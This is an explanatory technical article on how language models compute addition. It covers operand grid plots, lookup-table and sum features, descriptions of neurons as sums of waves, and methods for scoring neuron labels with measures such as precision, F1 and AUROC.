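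This version of the test also helps with patches that aren't rectangles. A round patch passes because its columns share a middle row and the shorter ones fit inside the longer ones. A patch stretched along a sum diagonal fails because its columns shift downwards from left to right. It is still a patch, but its shape already depends on the sum.

The strength of the response allows a stricter check. JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged, so where all four corners are active, the activations at opposite corners must have the same total. For the invented unit with the value a + b − 5, the activation is 2 on both "3+4=" and "4+3=", 1 on "3+3=", and 3 on "4+4=", so both totals are 4. The check does not work on attributions, because their gradients can change between prompts.

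The constraint also helps catch wrong labels. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from text examples alone, they mistook a _6 + _9 feature for a "sum = _5" feature because of the numbers that followed in the text. A "sum = _5" label is therefore suspect on a feature that reads the operands directly.

### What lookup-table features contribute

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that there must be a step between copying the operands to the "=" token and representing a property of their sum. In their account, lookup-table features perform that step.

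Detecting "the sum is 5" in the example takes only two such features. One receives 1 if a is 1 and another 1 if b is 4, and its threshold is 1.5, so it is active only on "1+4". The other works the same way for "2+3". A later unit adds their activations, so it responds to both prompts. On "1+3", each feature receives only 1, which is below its threshold, so the later unit receives nothing. The thresholds between the two steps discard partial matches, which a unit that adds all the inputs in one step can't do.

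A lookup-table feature is a logical AND of two conditions, and a sum feature acts roughly as an OR over many such combinations. The transcoder's weights fit this account. Ameisen and colleagues found that "say a number ending in 5" features receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, among others.

The constraint also helps explain why the table uses last digits. Suppose a sum feature responds whenever any of several one-step units is active, and no unit responds outside the feature's rule. For the rule "the sum is 95", any two cells on the diagonal form a failing rectangle, so each unit can cover only one cell and the rule would need 96 units. For "the sum ends in 5", each unit can cover a whole one-way lattice of 100 cells, so ten units are enough. A table for all ten last digits needs 100 such units, compared with 10,000 for a table of every pair of operands.

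But the constraint doesn't show that the intermediate step has to be a lookup table. A shape that covers half the grid passes the test, and a few of these shapes can also produce a diagonal. Each of the first three rows in the table below describes a unit that sets negative values to zero.

| a + b | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a + b − 94 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B: a + b − 95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
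| C: a + b − 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A − 2B + C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is also zero for every other sum, so a later unit that combines A, B and C in this way responds only to a sum of 95, without any lattices. This method requires the model to represent each operand's size to within less than 1, but many of Haiku's magnitude features are fuzzy. The transcoder's training also makes it less likely to find units like A, B and C. It penalises activity, so a feature that is active on half of all addition prompts incurs a larger penalty than one that is active on 1% or 2% of them.

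Both experiments and algebra support the case for lookup tables in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the _6 + _9 feature with one for _9 + _9 on the *Polymer* citation. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9 = 18.

### A lattice that accepts both orders

The same _6 + _9 feature is difficult to reconcile with the constraint, because Lindsey and colleagues describe it as responding to numbers ending in 6 and 9 "or vice versa", and a lattice that includes both orders fails the test. If (36, 59) and (59, 36) are active, the other two corners of their rectangle are (36, 36) and (59, 59). A feature that computed this response in one step would therefore also have to respond to _6 + _6 or _9 + _9 at least as strongly as it responds, on average, to the two correct cells.

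This follows directly from the constraint, though Ameisen and colleagues don't say so when they introduce it. Neither Anthropic paper mentions the two extra sets of cells when describing the feature, so readers have to check the published plot. The cells to check are those where both operands end in 6, such as (36, 36), and those where both end in 9, such as (59, 59). If either set is coloured, the label "_6 + _9" is incomplete, and the feature also promotes answers ending in 5 when the sum ends in 2 or 8. If both sets are blank and both orders of _6 + _9 are coloured, the feature relies on an earlier combination of the operands. There is a separate _9 + _9 feature, but it doesn't rule out either possibility, because two features can be active on the same cell.

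Blank corners would not be surprising. According to *Circuit Tracing*, lookup-table features take input from add features as well as from the operands, and an add feature can respond to either operand. Consider an invented add feature whose value is 1 plus the number of operands that end in 6. With a threshold of 1.5, its activation is 0, 2 or 3. A similar feature counts operands that end in 9, and a lookup-table feature adds the two activations:

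| Endings of the operands | From the 6 feature | From the 9 feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9, in either order | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| both 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| both 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| only one ends in 6 or 9 | 2 or 0 | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| neither ends in 6 or 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3.5, the lookup-table feature is active only on the two-way lattice, a pattern that takes two steps to compute instead of one.

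### Where the constraint may not hold

The proof assumes that P(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c, with the same u, v and c for all 10,000 prompts in the grid. This assumption can fail for several reasons.

The model may combine the operands before the "=" token. Since b comes after a in the prompt, attention can carry information about a to b's position, where an MLP can combine the two. The "=" token then receives information from b's position that already depends on both operands. *Circuit Tracing* places most of the computation on the "=" token, so this is probably a minor concern for Haiku.

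Attention at the "=" token can cause a similar problem. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens. If one value of a draws more attention, less may remain for b, so b's contribution partly depends on a. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem within a single prompt by freezing the attention pattern. But Lindsey and colleagues note that the patterns vary between prompts, and an operand grid plot compares thousands of prompts.

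Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, N, which depends on both operands. In the simplest case, the unit is active when u(a) + v(b) is greater than θ × N(a, b). N has no effect on the outline of the shape if θ is 0, but small differences in N can matter if θ is 1. Suppose u + v is 10 on all four corners of a rectangle, and N is 9.9 on one pair of opposite corners and 10.1 on the other. The unit is then active on the first pair, where (u + v)/N is about 1.01, and inactive on the second, where it is about 0.99. A 2% variation in N is enough here only because the unit barely exceeds its threshold. If its activation were five times the threshold, N would have to vary about fivefold. A failing rectangle is therefore much better evidence of an intermediate step if its active cells are strong than if they are faint.

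Later features don't have to meet the constraint because the residual stream they read already contains the results of earlier layers. This is how sum features can have diagonal plots. Failing the test is therefore evidence against a one-step computation, but passing it doesn't show that a unit is early, since a late unit can have a striped plot too.

The most serious exception is the gated neuron, which multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give the formula for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single neuron it amounts to

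activation = SiLU(g · x) × (r · x)

where x is the block's input, g and r are two lists of weights, and SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t)). SiLU has the same sign as t and is close to t when t is large. Even if each reading is a sum of separate contributions from a and b, their product contains terms that depend on both.

One such neuron can do what the constraint forbids. Suppose that g · x is a + b − 4 and r · x is 6 − (a + b):

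| Prompt | g · x | r · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+2 | −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| 1+3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1+4 or 2+3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2+4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3+4 | 3 | −1 | −2.86 |

The activation is positive only when the sum is 5. With the readings a + b − 87 and 97 − (a + b), it would be positive exactly on the band from 88 to 96. A plot that coloured only positive values would show a clean diagonal or band, but the neuron also has large negative values elsewhere that affect the block's output.

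Feucht and colleagues found that Llama combines the operands in the MLP of layer 18. At the last token, they identified small parts of the residual stream that hold each operand and replaced their contents with those from another prompt. Doing this just before the MLP changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time on questions about months, weekdays and hours. Just after the MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the result worked almost every time. They found the same pattern in plain addition, and traced the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP.

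We would expect this if gated neurons compute a property of the sum in one step, but a single layer of lattice neurons could produce it too. The neurons for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 could all write "ends in 5" to the residual stream, even if no single neuron responds to the sum. Feucht and colleagues plot each neuron's activation averaged over all prompts with the same sum, which hides the difference between a lattice and a diagonal. To avoid this averaging, a reader can apply the rectangle test to Goodfire's interactive heatmaps, using a cutoff above zero.

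The exception also affects what a transcoder can show about a gated model. Transcoder features like those used for Haiku have no gate, so a feature that reads only separate information about the operands can't reproduce a neuron that responds directly to their sum. Several lattice features that write the same output could together approximate the neuron, in which case lookup-table features would appear in the transcoder even if the model had no such units. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the lookup-table features to the architecture of both the model and the transcoder, because both apply a nonlinearity to a sum of inputs. That explanation doesn't apply to Llama. To find out whether lattices come before diagonals there, researchers need the grids of the neurons themselves.

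## Can the same patterns be read as sums of waves?

Instead of using rules about digits, we can describe the whole grid as a sum of regular waves, much as a chord is a sum of pure tones. Enough waves can reproduce any grid exactly, so a perfect fit alone is not evidence that the model uses waves. The description is informative if a few waves are enough, but it explains the model only if the model computes with them.

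### How a grid splits into waves

A wave on the 100 × 100 grid has the form

strength × cos(2π(ka + lb)/100 + shift)

where k and l are whole numbers called frequencies. The wave goes through k full cycles along the a side of the grid and l cycles along the b side. Its period is the distance between peaks, which is 100/k cells in the a direction. The wave with k = 10 and l = 0, for example, peaks at every tenth column.

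The two-dimensional Fourier transform finds the strength and shift of every wave. Roughly, it multiplies the grid by a wave, cell by cell, and averages the products. The average is large if the grid tends to be high where the wave is high, and close to zero if the two are unrelated. For convenience, the transform splits most waves into two components, (k, l) and (−k, −l), and writes −10 as 90. This gives 10,000 components, as many as there are cells, so no information is lost.

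Each shape from the earlier sections has its own place among the components:

| Rule | Where the components lie | Number |
|---|---|---|
| a ends in 6 | l = 0 | 10 |
| a is 36 | l = 0 | 100 |
| the sum is even | k = l | 2 |
| the sum ends in 5 | k = l | 10 |
| the sum ends in 95 | k = l | 100 |
| the operands are equal | k = −l | 100 |
| a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 | k and l both multiples of 10 | 100 |
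| "36+59" only | everywhere | 10,000 |

Vertical stripes don't change from row to row, so they contain only waves with l = 0, which don't vary with b. A wave with k = l depends only on a + b, which is why rules about the sum lie on the line k = l.

The transform treats the grid as if its opposite edges were joined, so it can't distinguish a sum of 95 from a sum of 195. The components of the rule "the sum ends in 95" therefore all lie on the line k = l. The rule "the sum is 95" also has components off that line, as does a band such as "the sum is near 92".

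*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses this transform to label units in a small network. Each wave explains a separate part of the variation in a grid, so its share follows directly from its strength, and a short list of frequencies can serve as the label.

### Ten components or a hundred

The rule "the sum ends in 5" gives the same result when the sum grows by 10, so every wave in its picture must also repeat after 10. On the line k = l, only the ten frequencies 0, 10, 20, ..., 90 meet this condition. They correspond to a constant and to waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. All ten components have the same strength, 1/10.

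The one-way lattice for _6 + _9 is the product of two sets of stripes, "a ends in 6" and "b ends in 9". Each set has ten components, so the product has 100, one for each pairing, each with a strength of 1/100. The lattice has a tenth as many coloured cells as the diagonals but ten times as many components.

Adding ten one-way lattices gives the diagonals for "the sum ends in 5". The 90 wave components off the line k = l cancel, and the ten on the line remain. This cancellation is the step from lookup-table features to a sum feature.

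But these counts describe the coloured cells, and a unit may have much less to compute, because its threshold creates new waves. Consider an invented unit with the preactivation

cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10)

The value is 2 if a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and at most 1.81 otherwise. With a threshold of 1.9, the unit colours exactly the one-way lattice. Two waves, one in each operand, can therefore produce a picture with 100 components. The parallelogram constraint also assumes this kind of separate sum.

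A threshold can also produce diagonals if the unit's inputs already include waves in the sum. The table compares the exact rule "the sum ends in 5" with two invented preactivations. One is a single wave of period 10, and the other adds waves of periods 5 and 2 with the same strength.

| Last digit of the sum | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
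| Period 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Periods 10, 5 and 2 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.5 | −2.12 | 0.5 | −1 |

With a suitable threshold, all three rows have the same coloured cells. The threshold for the single wave must lie between 0.81 and 1, so a little noise would colour the wrong diagonals. For the three waves, any threshold between 0.5 and 3 works, which is a good reason for a model to use several periods.

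### Small networks trained on modular addition

Researchers drew such grids for small networks before drawing them for language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They plotted a neuron's activation for all 113 × 113 pairs and saw a pattern that repeated 42 times along each side.

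Waves suit this task better than digits do. The answer wraps around from 112 to 0, so the grid behaves as if its opposite edges were joined. Since 113 is prime, no shorter cycle divides it evenly the way 10 divides 100.

The network relied on only five frequencies. For 433 of its 512 neurons, an expression built from sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with the fitted expressions, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3% and its accuracy stayed the same. When they kept only the parts that depend on a + b, the loss fell by 77%, so the rest of each neuron's picture did not help produce the answer.

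Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic*, also from 2023, gave a solution for a simpler network whose neurons square their input, as *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) recounts. Squaring turns separate waves into a wave in the sum. If a neuron receives cos(wa + α) + cos(wb + β), where w sets the frequency and α and β are shifts, its square contains the product

2 cos(wa + α) cos(wb + β) = cos(w(a + b) + α + β) + cos(w(a − b) + α − β)

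The network needs the first term on the right. The second term depends on the difference, and neurons with other shifts can cancel it.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, work with a version of this solution that gives a score of 2 to the correct answer and 1 to twice each operand. For 3 + 5, the answer 8 scores 2, while 6 and 10 score 1. They also tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 59, sometimes after looking up the value of a variable. Over all 3,481 operand pairs, the preactivations of neuron 70 looked almost identical to the predicted sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both with frequency 11. The period is 59/11, or about 5.4, which matches no decimal digit. The comparison covers one neuron, and the paper presents it as two pictures side by side, without a score for how closely they match.

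Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) report in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in preactivation for most of the 512 neurons in their network. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), all 512 neurons have one frequency each, but training doesn't guarantee this result. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs a neuron whose weights are still spread evenly over all frequencies when training permanently switches it off, so its activation grid would be blank.

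### Waves in language models

A language model adds ordinary numbers, which don't wrap around, and it learns from text written in decimal. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) still found waves in GPT-2-XL, an older model that they had trained further on addition until it was right 99.74% of the time. They converted the output of each layer's attention and MLP into scores for the possible answers, then looked for waves in those scores along the number line. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

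These waves identified which numbers shared a remainder with the answer, and slow waves indicated roughly how large the answer was. For "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108, one MLP raised the scores of all even numbers. This split resembles the one between the ones-digit path and the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A sharp last-digit rule also contains waves with periods 10, 5, 2½ and 2, so the periods alone don't settle which description is right. Such a rule would also contain an equally strong wave with period 3⅓, which is missing from the list.

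Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) applied the idea to operand grids in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums with operands from 0 to 99. In all three models, they could describe the representation of a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the number increases by 1, the representation moves one step along the line and turns by a fixed angle on each circle.

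To test this in GPT-J, the researchers gave the model a prompt with the wrong first operand, then inserted the internal state for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting a helix approximation of that state, built from nine functions of the number, raised the logit by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of the data. The helix did worse than that summary when the task was to multiply a number by 1.5, so it may not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

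They then looked at 4,587 neurons, about 1% of GPT-J's total, and fitted each one's preactivation with the formula

N(a, b) = straight-line terms in a, b and a + b, plus waves in a, b and a + b with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100

The formula has 27 adjustable numbers, while the grid has 10,000 cells. The model's own nonlinearity then acts on the result, so a neuron's activation is roughly a thresholded sum of waves. When the fitted values replaced the real ones and all other neurons were fixed at their averages, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

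The waves appear in the same order across layers as the shapes. In MLPs 14 to 18, the fits rely mostly on waves in a and b separately, which give stripes and lattices. From MLP 19 onwards, they rely mostly on waves in a + b, which give diagonals. GPT-J has no gated neurons, so the argument for an intermediate step should apply to it.

The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B is mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the sum accounted for less of its behaviour, and they suspect its gated neurons allow other methods. Feucht and colleagues later sorted their 28 addition neurons in the same model into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in their layer reduced it only to 86%.

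One of these neurons shows how the same pattern can be described as waves or as a lattice. On questions such as "what time will it be in six hours?", one of its two readings responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of added hours is one more than a multiple of 5. The neuron multiplies the readings, so a grid plot of the product would show a lattice of points where the two sets of stripes cross.

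### Features that don't repeat

Ameisen and colleagues see the wave account as complementary to their own and note that some of Haiku's important features have grids similar to those of the GPT-J neurons. But they raise two objections to treating waves as the whole explanation.

First, some important features don't repeat at regular intervals. For example, a feature for numbers that start with 9 covers 9, 90 to 99, and 900 to 999. Ameisen and colleagues say that such features, and those for numbers that start with 95, "aren't describable in Fourier terms". Strictly speaking, waves can describe them, but it takes many. On the grid, "a ends in 9" needs ten components, while "a starts with 9" needs all 100 components with l = 0. The helix has no circles for most of those components, so it would blur the feature. The grid is too small to show this problem for 95, because no other number below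 100 starts with 95.

Their second objection is that some of the weaker, roughly periodic features may be artefacts. If the model stores numbers on circles, a transcoder feature that reads almost any direction in that space will vary periodically, even if the model doesn't use that direction. A faint wave on a grid could then reflect how the model stores numbers rather than how it adds them.

Work on number tokens gives this worry some support. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10, yet a linear classifier could recover a number's last digit from its representation no better than chance. For the transformer,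 the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The LSTM's average representation did differ between last digits, but numbers with the same last digit varied too much for the classifier to tell the digits apart.

The number of samples can also create or hide a wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a clear wave of period 2 in GPT-J when they analysed 360 numbers, but not when they analysed 361. An odd number of samples doesn't contain a whole number of cycles of length 2. They kept the period because it mattered in their later tests, which are better evidence than a peak in the transform.

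### Measurements that could decide

The two descriptions often predict the same coloured cells, as the thresholded waves for the lattice and the diagonals show. They can also predict the same mistakes. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A model that gets the last digit right but the size slightly wrong would make these errors whether it used digit features or waves.

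The wave and digit-rule readings differ in the blank cells, where the unit is inactive. Suppose a unit is active on all sums that end in 5 and no others. If it follows a single wave of period 10, its preactivation will be much higher on sums ending in 4 than on sums ending in 0, whereas the digit rule gives no reason for the two to differ. Anthropic's operand plots show activations, which are zero for both sets of sums, so this comparison requires a plot of preactivations.

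Larger operands provide another comparison, because a wave of period 100 has the same value at 136 as at 36, whereas a feature for numbers near 36 should be inactive at 136. When Feucht and colleagues moved Llama's internal result for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, as they expected, but the probability of 114 also rose. All the periods they found divide 100, so their waves can't distinguish the two answers. A digit feature for "the sum ends in 14" couldn't either, so the result is evidence against a precise representation of size but not against digit rules in general.

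Changing the waves tests more directly whether Llama uses them. Feucht and colleagues turned the waves in layer 18 to the positions for a different sum, and the model's answers shifted to that sum. This is good evidence that Llama uses the waves, but the researchers had to make them ten times stronger than normal. They take this as a sign that the waves alone may not fully override later computation.

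The most decisive way to compare the two descriptions would be to run the same replacement test on both. A researcher would fit waves and digit rules to part of a unit's preactivation grid, giving each the same number of adjustable parameters, and check their predictions on the remaining cells. The researcher would then replace the real values in the model with each set of predictions and count the correct answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 75% comes from a test of this kind, but they compared their waves with the real preactivations, not with digit rules.

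## How can a label be scored instead of judged by eye?

A label such as "the sum ends in 5" predicts which cells will be coloured in a unit's plot, so a program can count how often the prediction is right. Someone still has to choose which labels to try, which measure to use and how high a score counts as a match. But other people can check those choices, and a program can apply them to thousands of units.

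### The measures on one small grid

Take an invented unit with these activations, for operands from 0 to 4:

```
b=4    3  0  0  0  0
b=3    0  4  2  0  0
b=2    0  0  3  1  0
b=1    0  0  0  2  0
b=0    0  0  0  0  0
  a=   0  1  2  3  4
```

The proposed rule is "the sum is 4", which covers the five cells from "0+4" to "4+0". The unit is active on four of them and inactive on "4+0". It is also weakly active on two cells where the sum is 5.

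Precision is the share of the unit's active cells that fit the rule, here 4 out of 6, or 67%. Recall is the share of the rule's cells on which the unit is active, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is a common way to combine them, and here it is 0.73. Some papers swap the two names. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the label as the prediction and the unit's activity as the truth, so its recall is the precision defined here.

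AUROC uses the strength of the response. It compares each of the rule's 5 cells with each of the other 20, which makes 100 pairs, and counts how often the rule's cell has the higher activation. The rule's cells with activations of 4, 3 and 3 each win all 20 pairs. The cell with an activation of 2 wins 19 and ties one, and the silent cell wins none and ties 18. Ties count half, so the total is 20 + 20 + 20 + 19.5 + 9 = 88.5 out of 100, and the AUROC is 0.885.

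Variance explained measures how well the rule predicts the activations themselves. The average activation is 2.4 on the rule's cells and 0.15 elsewhere. If we predict each cell's activation using the average for its group, the squared errors add up to 13.75. If we instead predict the overall average, 0.6, for every cell, they add up to 34. The rule therefore explains 1 − 13.75/34, or 60%, of the variance. The square root of this share, 0.77, is the correlation between the activations and the rule.

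The table compares this rule with three others on the same grid.

| Rule | Cells | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1+3" only | 1 | 17% | 100% | 0.29 | 1.00 | 35% |
| the sum is 4 | 5 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 | 0.89 | 60% |
| the sum is 4 or 5 | 9 | 100% | 67% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 47% |
| the sum is 4 or more | 15 | 100% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.70 | 18% |

Precision doesn't penalise a rule for being too wide, and recall doesn't penalise one for being too narrow. AUROC can also be high for a rule that is too narrow, and it is perfect for a rule that covers only the strongest cell. F1 and variance explained penalise both faults, but they are highest for different rules. F1 is highest for "the sum is 4 or 5" because it counts a faint cell as much as a strong one.

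Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by damaging correct labels and checking whether the score fell. In one test they removed half of a label's positive examples at random, and in the other they added an equal number of false ones. Only five measures passed both tests, among them F1 and correlation. With half the positives missing, AUROC, in the form used here, fell for only about 53% of the units. In a separate comparison on units whose function was already known, correlation best separated right labels from wrong ones. The data were images and ordinary text rather than sums, but the researchers traced most failures to concepts that are rare in the data, and many rules about sums hold for only a small share of a grid's cells.

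### Why the base rate matters

On the full grid of 10,000 cells, "the sum ends in 5" covers 1,000 cells, or 10%, and "the sum is 95" covers 96, or just under 1%. This share is the rule's base rate. It equals the precision that a unit would reach by responding to cells at random, and it also determines how much harm stray responses do. Suppose a unit is active on every cell that fits its rule and on 5% of the others:

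| Rule | Active cells that fit | Stray active cells | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sum ends in 5 | 1,000 | 450 | 69% | 0.975 |
| the sum is 95 | 96 | 495 | 16% | 0.975 |

The AUROC is the same because, for a unit that is either on or off,

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of the rule's cells that are active − share of the other cells that are active)

The base rate doesn't appear in this formula, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing rules of different sizes but can also make a poor label look good. Suppose a unit responds equally to every sum that ends in 5, and someone labels it "the sum is 95". The unit is active on all 96 cells that fit the label and on 904 of the other 9,904, so the AUROC is 0.95. However, the precision is 9.6%, and the label explains only about 9% of the variance.

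Plain accuracy, the share of cells on which the rule and the unit agree, is even less useful when few cells satisfy the rule. A unit that never responds agrees with "the sum is 95" on 99% of the grid.

### The first systematic labelling

Nikankin and colleagues introduced automatic labelling along with the plots themselves. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without giving any of them extra training in arithmetic. Their grids covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with operands from 0 to 300, as long as the answer fitted into one token. In Llama3-8B they labelled the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers, or 3,200 per operation. After looking through many grids by eye, they defined five types of rule, which they call heuristics:

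| Type | The neuron responds when | Versions tried |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | widths of 10, 30, 50 and 100 (2, 10 and 100 for division) |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | divisors 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result matches a three-digit pattern | patterns such as "1.2", where the dot stands for any digit |
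| Identical operands | a = b | one |
| Multi-result | the result belongs to a small set, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8 | sets of two to four results, for division only |

Digit patterns cover remainders after division by 10 and 100, so the modulo type leaves those out.

To compare a neuron with a rule, the program counts the prompts that fit the rule. Call this number k. It then lists the k prompts with the highest values on the neuron's grid and computes

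score = (prompts on the neuron's list that fit the rule) / k

For neurons that promote answers directly, the values are activations multiplied by the neuron's weight on the correct answer. A neuron gets the label if it scores at least 0.6. The neuron's list and the rule both contain k prompts, so precision and recall are equal and one number is enough. The method needs no threshold for calling a cell active, which suits neurons whose activation is rarely exactly zero.

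On the small grid above, k is 5 for "the sum is 4". Four of the five strongest cells fit that rule, so its score is 0.8. But "1+3" scores 1, and "the sum is 4 or 5" scores at least 6/9. All three rules pass, so the unit would get three labels.

Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% received at least one label. Nikankin and colleagues could not identify a pattern in the grids of the other 9%, although these neurons also mattered for the answer. They acknowledge that their types reflect what people find recognisable, and that a method without this bias would be better.

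### One threshold for rules of all sizes

A neuron whose response is unrelated to a rule will score close to the rule's base rate. That rate is 0.1 for "the sum ends in 5", far below the threshold of 0.6, but 0.5 for "a is even". A product is odd only if both operands are odd, so about three quarters of multiplication prompts fit the rule "the result is even". An unrelated neuron would score about 0.75 on that rule and receive the label.

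The follow-up study *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reused the labelling program and the 0.6 threshold on three Llama models, concentrating on neurons that matter for the same arithmetic problems in three different prompt formats. In Llama-3-8B, all 733 of these neurons for multiplication received a label, compared with 594 of 784 for addition. Every multiplication neuron in this group also received a label in the two smaller models. These results give some reason to suspect that some multiplication rules are too easy to match, though the study didn't test that explanation.

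Naganna and colleagues measured how much agreement between labels arises by chance. They labelled each neuron separately in each format, then divided the number of label types that two formats shared by the number that appeared in either. For multiplication, the average was 0.76, and it was still 0.57 after they shuffled the labels among the neurons. For addition, it was 0.70 before shuffling and 0.32 after. Agreement was well above chance in both cases, but the raw figure for multiplication greatly overstates it.

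### Do the labelled neurons matter where the labels predict?

Nikankin and colleagues also tested the labels by switching neurons off. For each rule, they sampled 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that didn't, all of which the model normally answered correctly. They set the activation of every neuron with that label to zero. On average, accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit the rule, where it dropped by 29% from an initial 95%.

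The drop is much smaller than it would be if each prompt depended on a single rule. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons have low recall, meaning they don't activate on many of the prompts that fit their label. Each prompt also fits several rules, so other neurons still support the right answer.

The prompts that don't fit the label are a good control for general damage to the model, but this test can't confirm the label's exact wording. For example, a neuron labelled "the result is between 150 and 180" might actually respond to results between 155 and 185. It would still be active mostly on prompts that fit the label, and switching it off would still harm performance most on those prompts.

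In a further experiment, the researchers found the rules that each prompt fits and switched off the neurons with the highest scores for those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose labels didn't fit the prompt. They repeated the experiment on versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of training, and at every stage, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is strong evidence for the labels as a group, because they predicted which neurons the model would need for a prompt before anyone had tested those neurons on it. The researchers concluded that the models combine many partial rules, a method they call a "bag of heuristics".

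### A search for ones-digit neurons

Arora and colleagues started with a rule and searched for neurons that fit it, rather than starting with important neurons and looking for rules. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 addition problems with operands from 0 to 99, worded as instructions. They kept neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total on a prompt, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate entries. For each of the ten possible last digits of the sum, they computed every entry's AUROC.

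The AUROC here uses attribution instead of activation, so it measures whether the neuron's estimated effect on the output distinguishes sums with the digit from other sums. A value near 1 means the effect is higher on sums with that digit, and a value near 0, which is just as informative, means it is lower. For example, one entry has an AUROC of 0.129 for sums that end in 2. Its average attribution is −1.77% on those sums and almost exactly zero on the rest.

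For every last digit, they found at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The best scores were:

| Last digit of the sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.955 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.945 | 0.977 |

The grids of these neurons show clean parallel diagonals, and their average attribution is much higher on sums that end in their digit. The best neuron for 1, for example, averages 2.40% on sums that end in 1 and 0.04% on other sums. A few neurons score highly for two digits, and it is unclear whether they follow one rule or several.

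The search found a role that was missing from descriptions based on ordinary text. One neuron had an AUROC of 0.990 for sums that end in 7. Its existing description, which was written automatically, mentioned years such as 2017 in texts about US presidents and history. 2017 ends in 7, but nothing in the description suggests addition.

### The modulus control

A search through thousands of neurons might find a good match for almost any rule. To check this, Arora and colleagues repeated their search using rules based on the sum's remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. Tracking whether a sum is divisible by 3 is of little use in decimal addition, so high scores for 3 would suggest that the method produces false matches.

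They found almost no neurons that track the sum's remainder after division by a small number. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, AUROCs stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6. The exceptions were one neuron for 2, which distinguishes odd sums from even ones, and one last-layer neuron for 5, which affects the output negatively when the sum is not divisible by 5. Both 2 and 5 divide 10, so a model could use these remainders to work out the last digit.

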